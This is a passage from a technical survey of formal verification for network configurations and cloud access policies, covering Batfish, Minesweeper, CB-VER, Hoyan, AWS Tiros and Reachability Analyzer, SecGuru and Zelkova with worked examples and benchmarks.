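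The new simulation is ordinary Java code. It finishes OSPF before starting BGP. It gives neighbouring routers different "colours" and lets only one colour exchange messages at a time. It also tracks the order in which announcements arrive, which real routers use to break ties. Some networks don't settle on stable routes in reality either, and Batfish reports these instead of forcing an answer.

For verification, Brown and colleagues replaced the solvers with BDDs. Batfish now pushes sets of packets through a graph of the network, as header space analysis does, but stores each set as a BDD. This helps most with devices that rewrite addresses. An SMT formula for the whole network needs variables for the packet before and after each such device, which they say doubles the variables per device. Batfish needs the second set only while the packets cross the device, then discards it. In the networks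 they measured, 261 variables described the packet, and other features added at most six, regardless of the number of routers. They put the destination address bits first in the variable order because filters test them most often. They also control how Batfish moves through the graph. For a question about a single destination, it can start there and work backwards, skipping most of the network.

On the one network that both versions could handle, the new Batfish computed the tables 1,500 times faster and verified them 12 times faster. But the developers had to build a replacement for the explanations, which Datalog had provided with almost no extra work.

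They then measured the new version on 11 real networks, using a laptop. Six of them give an idea of the range:

| Network | Devices | Routes | Parsing | Computing the tables | One reachability query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus | 75 | 69,000 | 11.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.3 ms |
| Data centre | 124 | 151,000 | 4.9 s | 4.8 s | 0.9 ms |
| Hybrid of AWS and Cisco | 217 | 14,000 | 2.3 s | 2.0 s | 0.1 ms |
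| Backbone | 244 | 774,000 | 13.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.5 ms |
| Data centre | 1,283 | 180,000 | 46.6 s | 47.7 s | 7.7 ms |
| Data centre | 2,735 | 15.9 million | 71.6 s | 200.6 s | 52.7 ms |

Before the first query, Batfish also builds the graph, which took 19 seconds for the largest network. The whole job for that network, including 100 queries, takes less than five minutes. Running time depends more on a network's design than on its size. The data centre with 124 devices took less time than the campus with 75, because data centres tend to have simpler policies.

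This speed makes it practical to check every change. One engineer planning to change how a network connected to its internet provider thought that only two routers needed editing. After several rounds with Batfish, the plan had grown to ten routers, because their policies interacted in ways the engineer had not expected. Many problems can be found without a simulation. A plain search for filters that the files mention but never define would have caught the university's misspelled name and pointed straight to the faulty line.

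But these checks all require the change to exist in a file. Brown and colleagues report that most organisations still make changes by hand, and the exact commands may not exist until an engineer logs into the router and types them. They consider this the biggest obstacle to wider use, ahead of ambiguous instructions such as "these machines should reach those" and the undocumented behaviour of router software.

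### Checking every environment at once

Each simulation covers one environment, so checking every pair of interface failures in the first university network would take 19,701 simulations. Announcements from outside the network create far more environments. If each of the 52 customers may or may not announce some prefix, that prefix alone has 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, combinations.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents Minesweeper, a tool that represents environments as unknowns in a formula instead of listing them. It builds a formula N for the network's behavior and a formula P for the property, then uses an SMT solver to check whether N ∧ ¬P has a solution. A solution is an environment and a packet for which the property fails.

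N doesn't follow messages from router to router. It describes only the stable states, in which no router would change its choice given what its neighbours have chosen. In the example with the faulty filter, let e stand for c1's announcement and e′ for what remains of it after n2's filter. If dst is the packet's destination, then the filter and the link become

e′.valid ⇔ e.valid ∧ failed(c1, n2) = 0 ∧ dst ∈ 2.2.2.0/24.

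Another constraint makes each router's best route equal to one of the routes it receives and at least as good as all the others. A router forwards to the neighbour that supplied its best route. It can reach the customer if it has a direct link there and uses it, or if it forwards to a router that can:

canReach(n3) ⇔ (forwards(n3, n1) ∧ canReach(n1)) ∨ (forwards(n3, n2) ∧ canReach(n2)).

To allow for one failure, we require that the "failed" variables sum to at most 1. If we also assume that c1 and c2 both announce 3.3.3.0/24, the solver should find a solution in which failed(c2, n1) = 1, even though we didn't specify which link fails.

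An example from Beckett and colleagues shows why the formula has to cover all routes together. Router R1 links to an outside network, N1, and router R2 links to two others, N2 and N3. All three networks offer a route to the same destination, and R3, which sits behind R1, should use the one through N1. R1 ranks the routes N2, N1, N3, and R2 ranks them N3, N2, N1.

- With only N1's announcement in view, R1 uses N1 and the property holds.
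- When N2's is added, R2 passes it to R1, which prefers it, and the property fails.
- When N3's is added too, R2 chooses N3 and passes on only that route. R1 ranks it below N1, so the property holds after all.

A tool that examines paths separately can stop at either of the first two answers.

In a preprint, Beckett and colleagues checked 152 networks of a large cloud provider, each with 2 to 25 routers, that had been running for years. They found 96 violations of two properties (the published version covers four properties and counts 120 violations). Of the 96, 67 concerned the addresses that engineers use to log into the routers. An outside network could announce the same address with a short path and divert the engineers' connections to itself. These faults appear only when an outsider makes a particular announcement, so a simulation would miss them unless someone thought to try it. Checking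 the login addresses took at most 60 milliseconds per network. On artificial data centres with hundreds of routers, most of the harder properties took minutes to check, and only after optimisations that made the solver up to 460 times faster.

In exchange, Minesweeper models networks in less detail and can handle only much smaller ones. It can't detect problems that occur while the routers are still settling on routes. If a network has no stable state, the formula has no solution and Minesweeper reports that the property holds, even though the real network never settles. Each formula describes one packet at a time, which makes it hard to check whether what happens to one packet depends on another. The solver, like Anteater's, also returns only one violation at a time.

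### Checking one router at a time

Another way to cover all environments is to check each router separately. Someone writes a contract for every router that describes the routes it may end up with. A solver then checks each router against its contract, assuming that its neighbours' routes satisfy theirs. The formulas stay small as the network grows, and many processors can work on them at once.

These checks can be circular. Suppose the contracts for routers B and E each require a route to A. If B's check assumes a route from E, and E's check assumes a route from B, both checks pass even though neither router may ever have a route. Earlier modular tools prevented this by requiring more information from the user. *CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirigami needs the exact routes on which the network will settle, Lightyear needs a path along which the routes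 travel, and Timepiece needs a description of how each router's routes change over time. Timepiece also assumes that all the routers act in step.

CB-VER asks for two sets of routes per router. I(v) contains every route that router v might select at any moment, and Q(v) contains the routes on which it should eventually settle. The tool checks that I(v) really does cover everything v could select, and that every route in Q(v) satisfies the property. It then tests each link from a router u to a router v:

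If u has a route in Q(u) and sends it to v, which may currently have any route in I(v), will v then choose a route in Q(v)?

Links that pass form a "converges-before" graph. Its roots are routers whose route is in Q from the beginning and stays there, such as the router that owns the destination. If every router can be reached from a root along these links, every router's route eventually enters its Q and stays there. The argument is not circular, because each chain of reasoning starts at a root. Zhang and colleagues proved this result in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and the proof holds even if messages arrive late, out of order or more than once.

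In the paper's example, router A owns the destination, B and C have links to A, and E has links to B and C. E gives routes from B a preference of 300 and routes from C the default of 100. The property is that E ends up with a route that avoids C. The link from C to E fails the test because E may receive C's route first and use it temporarily. The link from B to E passes because a route with preference 300 replaces whatever route E had before. The links from A to B, A to C and B to E connect all four routers, which proves the property.

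The property also survives any k link failures if the graph stays connected after the removal of any k links. In the faulty filter example, c1 and c2 are the roots, and every router's Q is "has a route to 3.3.3.0/24". The link from c1 to n2 fails the test because the filter drops the announcement. The link from c2 to n1 passes, and the other routers connect to the roots only through it. The property therefore holds, but the graph does not guarantee it if that link fails.

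Zhang and colleagues compared CB-VER with Timepiece and with their own version of Minesweeper's method. CB-VER verified four properties on data-centre networks of up to 2,000 routers in at most 20 minutes each, using 16 processors. Timepiece was about as fast on these networks, and faster for plain reachability. The Minesweeper-style tool, which ran on a single processor, did not finish checking one of the properties within 24 hours on a network of 180 routers. On Internet2, a real wide-area network with 10 internal routers, 283 outside neighbours and over 100,000 lines of configuration, CB-VER took between 22 seconds and two minutes per property. Timepiece took 11 to 42 minutes, and the Minesweeper-style tool ran out of time or memory.

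Someone has to write the contracts for CB-VER. The seven data-centre and Internet2 benchmarks took between 22 and 61 lines of code each, and three of them needed two or three attempts. A failed check can mean that the configuration is wrong, that a contract is wrong, or that the property is true but CB-VER can't prove it. CB-VER reported four violations on Internet2. Zhang and colleagues confirmed them against their model, but other restrictions in the real network may rule them out.

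### Simulation at Alibaba

Hoyan is a verifier that Alibaba has used since 2018 on the wide-area network connecting its data centres. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Hoyan more than halved the failure rate of updates to the network in 2019. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes its redesign. By then the network had grown from a few hundred routers to more than 2,000, with millions of prefixes and billions of traffic flows, and operators who had once waited hours for answers wanted them in minutes.

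Hoyan simulates the network, as Batfish does. The old version ran on one server and needed over half an hour for the full network. The new one splits the announcements into 100 batches, which ten large servers simulate separately. It computes the routes in 6.6 minutes, then the path of every flow and the load on every link in another 3.6 minutes. Computing the routes takes 25 minutes when the core routers of the data centres are included, which brings the total to about ten thousand routers. The old version ran out of memory on that network. Alibaba decided against Lightyear's modular approach because the company's operators don't write a contract for each router and also need to check traffic loads.

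Many of Hoyan's checks are relational, meaning they compare the network before and after a change. For example, an operator can require that all routes to 10.0.0.0/24 have preference 300 after the change and that all other routes stay the same.

Yuan and colleagues describe a change that looked correct but would have caused an outage. Operators wanted traffic for one prefix to leave through a new router, B, instead of an old one, A. Two data-centre routers, M1 and M2, had a temporary rule that rejected everything from B. Both were supposed to have a second rule after it that accepted this prefix, but M1's was missing. This did no harm while the temporary rule was in place, but the operators planned to delete that rule. M1 would then have kept sending its traffic to A, which would have passed it to M2, which would have sent it to B. This would have overloaded the link from A to M2. A review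 of the planned commands would probably have missed the problem, because the plan didn't touch the part of M1's configuration where the rule was missing.

Errors of this kind made up 15.6% of the risks that Hoyan found in 2024. Wrong commands, such as misspelled names, accounted for 37.5%, and flaws in the design of a change for 34.4%. Hoyan handles over a hundred requests in a typical week and stops tens of risky changes a year. Misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. That share also depends on how often other things break, but so large a drop is hard to explain without fewer bad changes. The remaining misconfiguration incidents come from settings that Hoyan doesn't model, such as the maximum packet size.

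Hoyan can also pass a bad change when the operator specifies too few requirements. In one case, an operator typed "ip-prefix" where the router expected "ipv6-prefix", and the router would have applied the change to every IPv6 route. The intended routes would still have moved as planned, so the main check passed. Hoyan caught the mistake because it also predicted overloaded links and the operator then added the requirement that all other routes stay the same. In another case, the operator left that requirement out, and Hoyan verified the change. When the operators applied it, other routes changed unexpectedly, and the operators had to undo the change. Alibaba now adds the requirement by default.

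## How does AWS work out which machines in a virtual network can be reached?

AWS runs its own virtual networks, so it can define in logic what each component does and use the same definitions for all its customers, whereas Batfish and Hoyan have to model the behavior of other companies' routers.

A verification tool can also read the whole state of a virtual network through the management interface, which returns the machines, routes and firewall rules. The tool doesn't have to log in to thousands of devices or wait for late reports. AWS's *Required API permissions for Reachability Analyzer* lists the "describe" calls that AWS's own analysis tool uses to gather this data. Outsiders can do the same, and Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* loads an AWS network from files that the interface returns. This access is useful because older methods work badly in the cloud. For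 example, traceroute doesn't show where or why a packet fails to get through a live AWS network.

Working out which machines can be reached is difficult because AWS networks have many different kinds of components. Backes and colleagues counted more than 30 networking concepts in 2019, including load balancers, which spread traffic over a group of machines that may grow automatically, and peering connections, which join two virtual networks.

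### Tiros

Tiros, the tool Backes and colleagues built at AWS, combines a specification, a snapshot and a query. The specification has about 50 types (such as machine, subnet and port), 200 predicates (such as "this machine is in that subnet") and more than 240 rules. The snapshot becomes a list of facts, for example hasSubnet(web-1, web subnet).

Tiros passes all this to one of three reasoning engines. Soufflé runs Datalog, MonoSAT is an SMT solver, and Vampire proves theorems in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". The engines have different strengths and limits, so the team maintained a separate translation of the specification for each.

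Suppose an engineer who is fixing the website in the running example adds a firewall rule that opens port 22 on the web servers to everyone, and forgets to remove it. The question for Tiros is which machines the internet can reach on port 22. In Datalog, with the names slightly simplified, it is

r(I, E) ← hasEni(I, E) ∧ isPublicIP(A) ∧ reachPublicTcpUdp(ingress, TCP, E, 22, A, 40000).

E is a network interface, the virtual counterpart of a network card. The rule puts machine I and its interface E in the answer if a TCP packet from port 40000 at some public address A can reach E on port 22.

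The snapshot contains facts about the web server's interface, its public address, the new firewall rule and the route to the internet gateway. The specification's rules use these facts to derive that the packet can reach the interface, and the query rule adds the web server to the answer. A database server has no public address and no route to the gateway, so the rules can't derive the same fact for it. Any machine missing from the answer is unreachable in the model. As written, the query covers only one outside port, 40000, so the answer could be wrong if a filter treated outside ports differently.

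For MonoSAT, Tiros draws a graph with a node for each component and an edge for each step that a packet might take. Every edge is a true-or-false variable, and it is open only if the packet satisfies certain conditions. The packet's protocol, addresses and ports are unknowns. For a web server at 10.0.0.5, two of the conditions are

dstAdr ≠ 10.0.0.5 ⇒ ¬edge(web subnet, interface)

srcAdr ≠ 10.0.0.5 ⇒ ¬edge(interface, web subnet).

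Firewall rules become conditions of the same kind. To ask the question, Tiros adds a start node with an edge to the internet, and an end node with an edge from every machine. It then requires that

reaches(start, end) ∧ protocol = 6 ∧ dstPort = 22,

where 6 is the number for TCP. Before the engineer's edit, the firewall closes the edges into the web servers to any packet for port 22, so the formula has no solution. After the edit it has one, which gives both a packet and the path it takes. An ordinary solver would need reachability spelled out router by router, as in Minesweeper's canReach formulas, but MonoSAT has it built in.

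Some components change a packet's addresses. Bayless, Backes and colleagues explain in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* that Tiros handles these by making several copies of the graph, each with its own packet variables. A component that rewrites packets has an edge from one copy to the next.

### Speed in 2019

Amazon Inspector, a service that looks for security weaknesses, began to use Tiros in November 2018. Backes and colleagues picked 10,000 network snapshots at random from those it evaluated that December and ran both solvers on them:

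| Solver | Fastest | Median | 90th percentile | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soufflé | 4.1 s | 5.1 s | 5.5 s | 45.1 s |
| MonoSAT | 0.8 s | 1.39 s | 1.79 s | 2.6 s |

These networks were fairly small: the largest needed only 7,517 Datalog facts. To find the limits, the team generated five families of artificial networks with 100 to 100,000 machines and searched for every open path from the internet to any machine. Soufflé handled 10,000 machines in most families but never 100,000, while MonoSAT handled 100,000 in most families.

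The order was reversed in one family of networks, where MonoSAT needed almost an hour for 10,000 machines and Soufflé needed 81 seconds. These networks had a vast number of different paths, and MonoSAT needs a separate call for each one, whereas Datalog derives all the answers in one run. Soufflé spent about 45 of its 81 seconds compiling the query, which AWS can avoid by storing compiled queries.

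The theorem prover Vampire scaled so badly that Backes and colleagues left out its timings. In first-order logic, stating that a network contains only certain machines takes one long clause of the form "x is machine 1, or machine 2, or machine 3", continuing through every machine. Provers like Vampire work by combining clauses, and they perform poorly on very long ones.

The paper measures Tiros's speed but doesn't compare its answers with what packets do on live networks. AWS was already using Tiros to gather evidence for audits of its own services. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates used it to prove properties of new network designs before deploying them, to rule out paths an intruder could use to take data out.

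### Explaining why a path is blocked

Engineers often have the opposite problem, a connection that should work and doesn't. Most diagnostic tools stop at the first component that rejects the packet, so the engineer has to fix that component and run the tool again to find the next obstacle. Bayless and colleagues extended Tiros to show a complete path to the destination and everything that blocks it.

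When no path exists, the constraints in the formula contradict one another. A minimal correction subset is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and from which none can be put back without restoring the contradiction. Tiros must not remove just any constraint, so it sorts them into three groups:

- **U**: settings that the customer can change, such as routes and firewall rules.
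- **N**: fixed behaviour of AWS networks. For example, customers normally can't redirect traffic for addresses inside their own virtual network.
- **H**: the query itself and internal details of the model, which must stay.

The algorithm first checks that H has a solution on its own. It then removes as little as possible from N to make N and H consistent, which usually means removing nothing. Next it removes a minimal set from U so that everything left has a solution. That solution contains a path, and the removed constraints are the reasons the path is blocked. If the algorithm had to remove anything from N, it shows the path only up to the first obstacle that the customer can't change.

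Suppose a database server in the running example needs to download an update from the internet over port 443. The firewall allows this, but the server has no route to the internet gateway and no public address. Fixing only one of these problems would leave the contradiction in place, so the analysis would report both.

If the engineer does not want to give a database server a public address, they can require the path to pass through a NAT gateway, which sends traffic out under its own address on behalf of private machines. If the network already has one, the only remaining obstacle is a missing route to it. Bayless and colleagues use a similar example to show why it helps to see the whole path before changing anything. The tool only shows how to open a connection, so the engineer still has to decide whether it should be open.

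They claim that the result always has the fewest possible obstacles. Their definition guarantees only that every listed obstacle is necessary for the path shown, and a different path might have fewer.

In a test on 1,000 randomly chosen customer queries for which no path existed, the method produced a complete path for 63.2%, a partial path for 7.4%, and nothing for 29.4%. Most of the failures were queries between networks with no connection, which AWS handles separately. Of the complete paths, 60% had a single obstacle and 97% had at most three. Establishing that no path existed took 2.1 seconds on average, and the explanation took another 0.3 seconds.

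### What AWS offers now

AWS released this method in December 2020 as part of VPC Reachability Analyzer (a VPC, or "virtual private cloud", is a customer's virtual network on AWS). The service still relies on Tiros. The user guide, AWS's *Reachability Analyzer*, has an example that answers the port 22 question for a single machine. The result lists each step, including the gateway that changes the public address to a private one and the firewall rule that allows port 22 from anywhere, so the engineer can see which rule to remove. An analysis can take a few minutes.

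AWS now has four tools that answer questions of this kind:

| Tool | Question | Some documented limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability Analyzer | Can this source reach this destination? | IPv4 only; both ends in one Region (a geographical area of AWS's cloud); fails if the network changes during the analysis |
| Amazon Inspector | Which ports on the customer's machines are open to traffic from outside the virtual network? | Virtual machines only; runs every 12 hours |
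| Network Access Analyzer | Does any path match a pattern that the customer describes? | IPv4 only; one account and one Region; stops after 4 hours |
| Security Hub Network Scanning | Which ports accept a connection from the internet? | TCP only; selected ports; runs about every 12 hours |

Many machines have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and Reachability Analyzer may report such a machine as unreachable even though it is open over IPv6. When the tool does find a path, it displays only the shortest one, so another may remain open after an engineer closes it. Since May 2025, customers can exclude a component from the analysis. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) suggests excluding the network firewall, so that any path the tool finds avoids inspection.

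Network Access Analyzer can report blocked paths and miss open ones. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), it ignores the rules of network firewalls, so it may report a path that a firewall blocks. It also doesn't report paths that leave one virtual network, cross the internet and enter another. Batfish's guide traces a login attempt along such a route, between machines in two AWS Regions, and shows that it succeeds. When many paths match a pattern, Network Access Analyzer returns only a representative sample.

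Backes and colleagues had called their specification the first complete formalisation of AWS networking. Bayless and colleagues make the narrower claim that Tiros finds a path whenever one exists within the features it supports, so for those features a "no path" result means that no path exists.

Unlike the other three, Network Scanning, which AWS added in July 2026, attempts connections from outside the customer's account. AWS's *Network Scanning in Security Hub* explains that this is because a configuration shows only what could be reachable. A configuration snapshot can differ from the live network, but the scanner may miss an open port if it doesn't try it.

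### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft began to use formal verification in its Azure cloud before Tiros existed. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, describe SecGuru, which checks the filter lists on routers and firewalls. It turns each list into a formula for the packets that the list lets through. If rᵢ(x) means that packet x matches rule i, then for an ordered list

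Pᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) ∨ Pᵢ₊₁(x) if rule i allows,

Pᵢ(x) = ¬rᵢ(x) ∧ Pᵢ₊₁(x) if rule i denies,

and the formula after the last rule is "false", because the device drops any packet that no rule matches.

The SMT solver Z3 then checks the formula against contracts, which describe traffic that the list must allow or block. SecGuru can also compare two versions of a list. Only the new version allows packets that satisfy P₂ ∧ ¬P₁, and it newly blocks those that satisfy P₁ ∧ ¬P₂. SecGuru reports these as ranges instead of single packets, which makes a wrong or missing rule easier to spot.

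An example in the paper shows how easily people get such comparisons wrong. A rule at the edge of a data centre drops packets that arrive from the internet with internal source addresses, and an engineer narrows its range from 171.64.0.0/15 to 171.64.0.0/18. The paper lists the newly allowed sources as 171.64.64.0/18 and 171.64.128.0/17, which now belong to networks that connect over the internet. But the old range also included the 65,536 addresses in 171.65.0.0/16, and the edit unblocks those too unless a rule missing from the printed list still blocks them.

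SecGuru usually checks a list in a fraction of a second, and it continuously monitors thousands of devices. But it examines each list on its own, so it can't determine whether a packet gets all the way across a network. A later Microsoft tool, RCDC, checks forwarding tables. According to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019), both tools establish properties of the whole network by checking individual devices against contracts, without a global snapshot. The contracts come from the architecture of Microsoft's data centres. AWS's customers arrange their networks as they like, so Tiros has no common architecture from which to derive contracts and needs a global snapshot.

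Microsoft offers its customers a tool called network verifier, which is closer to Reachability Analyzer. It checks one source and destination at a time and covers a fixed list of Azure features. Microsoft warns that features outside the list may make real traffic behave differently from the tool's results.

Oracle's Network Path Analyzer runs an existing tool, Batfish, on a full snapshot of the customer's configuration, so Oracle didn't have to write its own specification from scratch. Oracle's guide, *Network Path Analyzer*, lists many cases that the analyzer can't handle. The analyzer ignores IPv6 and doesn't detect routing loops. If a path passes through certain firewalls, the result is "Indeterminate", so the engineer knows that the question is still open. If a path passes through a load balancer, the result is "No Route" even when traffic can get through, and an engineer who didn't know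 this could mistake it for proof that a machine is isolated. Oracle advises customers to run two tests in that case, one up to the load balancer and one beyond it.

Oracle also warns that the tool can leak information. A snapshot covers the whole network, and although the tool hides components that a user has no permission to see, the user still learns whether a path exists. By running many tests, a malicious user could work out which services exist and how the network protects them.

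## How can a permission policy be proved to grant no more than intended?

Even if Tiros proves that the internet cannot reach the database servers in the running example, a stranger might still be able to read the nightly backups in the storage bucket. That depends on the bucket's access policy, which Zelkova can check.

A request needs a matching allow rule and no matching deny rule, and Zelkova expresses this as a formula. AWS calls the rules statements. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the formulas for the allow statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on are those for the deny statements, the policy grants exactly the requests that satisfy

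(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …).

A policy statement matches a request when it lists the request's principal (whoever makes it), action and resource, and all of the statement's conditions hold, such as a limit on the address the request comes from.

### An exam and its answers

In their 2018 paper on access policies, Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a bucket called cs240, which holds a university exam and its answers.

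| Policy X | Policy Y |
| --- | --- |
| Allow students to read Exam.pdf | Allow everyone to read any file in cs240 |
| Allow teaching assistants to read Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf | Deny students permission to read Answer.pdf |

With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the formulas are

X = (a = read ∧ p = students ∧ r = "cs240/Exam.pdf") ∨ (a = read ∧ p = assistants ∧ (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" ∨ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"))

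Y = (a = read ∧ r begins with "cs240/") ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ p = students ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf").

Zelkova checks whether Y allows everything that X allows by asking a solver for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. Any request that satisfies X reads a file in cs240, so it matches Y's allow statement. Y could then refuse it only through the deny statement, which applies only when a student reads the answers. X lets students read only the exam, so no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. X ⇒ Y therefore holds for every request, which means that X is less-or-equally permissive than Y.

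The reverse fails. The formula Y ∧ ¬X has many solutions, including

p = a stranger, a = read, r = "cs240/Answer.pdf".

Y's allow statement applies to everyone, and its deny statement applies only to students. A student who isn't logged in counts as a stranger, so they can read the answers the policy was supposed to hide. If a teacher later puts the class roster in the same bucket, everyone can read that too.

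The 2018 version of Zelkova did not show the user such a request. When it compared two policies, it reported only whether the first was less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Backes and colleagues listed counterexamples as future work.

### Wildcards, addresses and missing conditions

Real policies contain patterns, address ranges and conditions, and Zelkova translates each into constraints that a solver can handle.

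Zelkova translates most patterns into simple statements about strings. The pattern "cs2\*/Exam\*" matches a string r if r begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam". The string "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but these parts overlap, and "ab\*bc" matches only strings of at least four characters. Zelkova therefore adds the constraint r ≠ "abc". This translation fails for patterns with more than two asterisks because it loses the order of the parts. For example, "acbd" begins with "a", contains "b" and "c", and ends with "d", but it does not match "a\*b\*c\*d". Zelkova uses regular expressions for these patterns and for any that contain a question mark.

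An address becomes a row of 32 bits. The condition that a request must come from 11.22.33.0/24 becomes

(address AND 255.255.255.0) = 11.22.33.0,

where the AND operation sets the last eight bits to zero. For 11.22.0.0/16 it sets the last sixteen to zero. The solver can then prove that every address satisfying the first condition also satisfies the second.

Conditions are harder to read correctly because a request may lack the detail that a condition mentions. Backes and colleagues give the example of two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message on condition that its source is "mytopic". The first uses an ordinary comparison, which becomes

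source exists ∧ source = "mytopic".

The second puts the prefix "ForAllValues" in front of the comparison, and the formula becomes

source exists ⇒ source = "mytopic".

A message with no source specified fails the first condition but passes the second, so anyone can write to the second queue, even though its policy looks at least as strict as the first queue's.

Zelkova gives each question to several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. Ordinary solvers sometimes cannot answer questions about patterns. For example, neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine whether any string matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". No string does, because the first pattern requires everything the second does plus one more "b". Zelkova's developers therefore wrote an extension of Z3 that turns patterns into finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time.

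### Using one policy as a limit on another

Zelkova needs only one basic operation, comparing two policies. To check a property of a policy, an engineer writes the property as a second policy, called a boundary policy, and compares the two.

Suppose the university wants people to read files in its computer science buckets only from its own virtual network. The boundary policy has two statements. One allows anyone to read files if the request comes from that network. The other allows anyone to do anything except read files. The second statement would be unsafe in a real policy, but the boundary is used only for comparison and is never attached to a bucket. It makes the comparison ignore writing, listing and other actions the rule does not cover. If a policy allows a request that the boundary does not, that request must be an attempt to read a file from outside the network. Policy Y fails this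 test. So does the more careful policy X, because it lets students read the exam from home.

That boundary is an upper limit. Reversing the comparison sets a lower limit, which requires the policy to allow everything in the boundary so that people or programs that need access aren't locked out. Amazon GuardDuty, a service that looks for signs of attack, uses Zelkova in this way to check that a new customer's policy gives GuardDuty the permissions it needs.

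The bucket in the running example could have one limit of each kind. The upper limit would allow anyone to read files whose names begin with "images/" and the database server to do anything. The lower limit would allow the database server to write files whose names begin with "backups/". Shortening "images/\*" to "\*" in the policy would break the upper limit, and deleting the statement about backups would break the lower one.

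### What "public" means

Many customers will never write a boundary policy, but nearly all would want to know if a bucket is open to the world. To label buckets public or not public, AWS needs an exact definition of public access. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) lists three requirements for the definition. It has to match what customers mean by "public", be precise enough for a proof, and require no extra information from the customer.

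The last requirement means that AWS must infer from the policy itself whom the customer trusts. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains the idea. A policy can reasonably trust account 111122223333, because somebody owns and controls that account. It can't reasonably trust everyone whose first name is Andrew, because nobody controls who is called Andrew. The post applies this idea to three policies:

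- The first lets anyone in the organisation o-12345678 read the files. This could be hundreds of thousands of users, but the policy is not public, because one identifiable body controls who belongs to the organisation.
- The second lets in only a user named Alice, who has the tag "finance", belongs to some organisation, uses two-factor authentication and an encrypted connection, and calls from the private address 10.20.30.40. This policy is public. A stranger can open an AWS account, create an organisation and a user called Alice, attach the tag, and give a machine in a private network that address.
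- The third lets everyone read the files and then denies everyone outside o-12345678. It is not public, despite the first statement.

AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes a check that starts by assuming a policy is public. The policy counts as non-public only if it restricts access to fixed values of certain attributes, such as an account, an organisation or a virtual network. A value with a wildcard is not fixed, so a policy that admits requests from "vpc-\*" is public, while one that admits requests from "vpc-91237329" is not. When in doubt, the check treats a policy as public. For example, a policy that lets everyone perform an action that does not exist counts as public, because AWS might add that action later.

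*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) calls the formal version of this property "Trust Safety". The method removes the access that the policy gives to trusted parties and translates the rest into a formula. If nothing satisfies the formula, the policy is not public. Often what remains is so simple that the program can check this without calling a solver.

### Too many addresses

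Internet addresses do not fit this scheme well. A company may own all of 19.0.0.0/8, so a policy that admits those 16.8 million or so addresses may be sensible. But a policy can list many such ranges, and 256 of them cover the whole IPv4 internet. After talking to customers, AWS decided that a policy is public if it admits more than 2²⁴ addresses, the size of a single /8 range. The storage documentation mentions only individual ranges broader than /8, or broader than /32 for IPv6, whereas the method of D'Antoni and colleagues counts all the addresses a policy admits.

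An SMT solver looks for one solution and doesn't count how many there are. The task here is to count the addresses from which at least one request succeeds, whoever makes it and whatever file it concerns. This is projective model counting, which counts the distinct values of one variable, here the address, across all solutions ("models") of a formula. General programs for counting solutions are too slow. D'Antoni and colleagues report that one of them, Quacky, takes more than 100 seconds on average for simple policies, while a customer who attaches a policy should get an answer within three seconds.

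Their solution is to sort the addresses into classes that the policy treats alike, as VeriFlow does with packets. In their example, a bucket's policy has four statements:

1. Allow anyone in account 444455556666 from 201.0.0.0/7.
2. Allow any user named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7.
3. Allow any user named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7.
4. Deny everyone from 14.0.0.0/8.

The first statement names an account, so its addresses don't count. The names Alice and Bob inspire no trust, which leaves only the addresses to limit access. The range 14.0.0.0/7 consists of 14.0.0.0/8 and 15.0.0.0/8, and the deny statement covers only the first half. So there are three classes to consider, and the solver needs to try only one address from each:

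| Class | Size | Does any request succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No, because of the deny statement |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, as Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, as Bob |

The total is 50,331,648, so the policy is public. A single formula can express this calculation by adding the sizes of all classes from which at least one request succeeds and testing whether the sum exceeds 2²⁴.

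This formula needs arithmetic, which one of the solvers that Zelkova uses doesn't support. A second version avoids arithmetic by working out beforehand which combinations of classes would exceed the limit. In this example, the smallest such combinations are 20.0.0.0/7 alone, or 14.0.0.0/8 and 15.0.0.0/8 together. The solver then only has to check whether every class in one of these combinations lets a request through.

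D'Antoni and colleagues tested the versions with and without arithmetic on 700,000 randomly chosen policies that contained addresses. Each version took 8 milliseconds on average. The version with arithmetic exceeded the three-second limit on 13 policies, and the version without it did so on 7.

### Refusing a public policy

Amazon's storage service, S3, applies this definition in its Block Public Access feature. If a customer turns on the feature's BlockPublicPolicy setting, S3 runs the check whenever someone tries to attach a policy to a bucket, and rejects any policy that is public. The setting therefore works as a change gate, a program outside the proposer's control that must approve a change before it is applied. If the solvers run out of time, AWS treats the policy as public.

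A second setting, RestrictPublicBuckets, restricts a bucket that already has a public policy to AWS's own services and authorised users in the owner's account. This can also cut off people the owner meant to admit. In AWS's example, a policy's three statements admit an AWS logging service, a second account and the general public. The third statement makes the whole policy public, so the second account loses access too. It regains access if the owner deletes the third statement. The other two settings deal with access control lists, an older way of sharing files.

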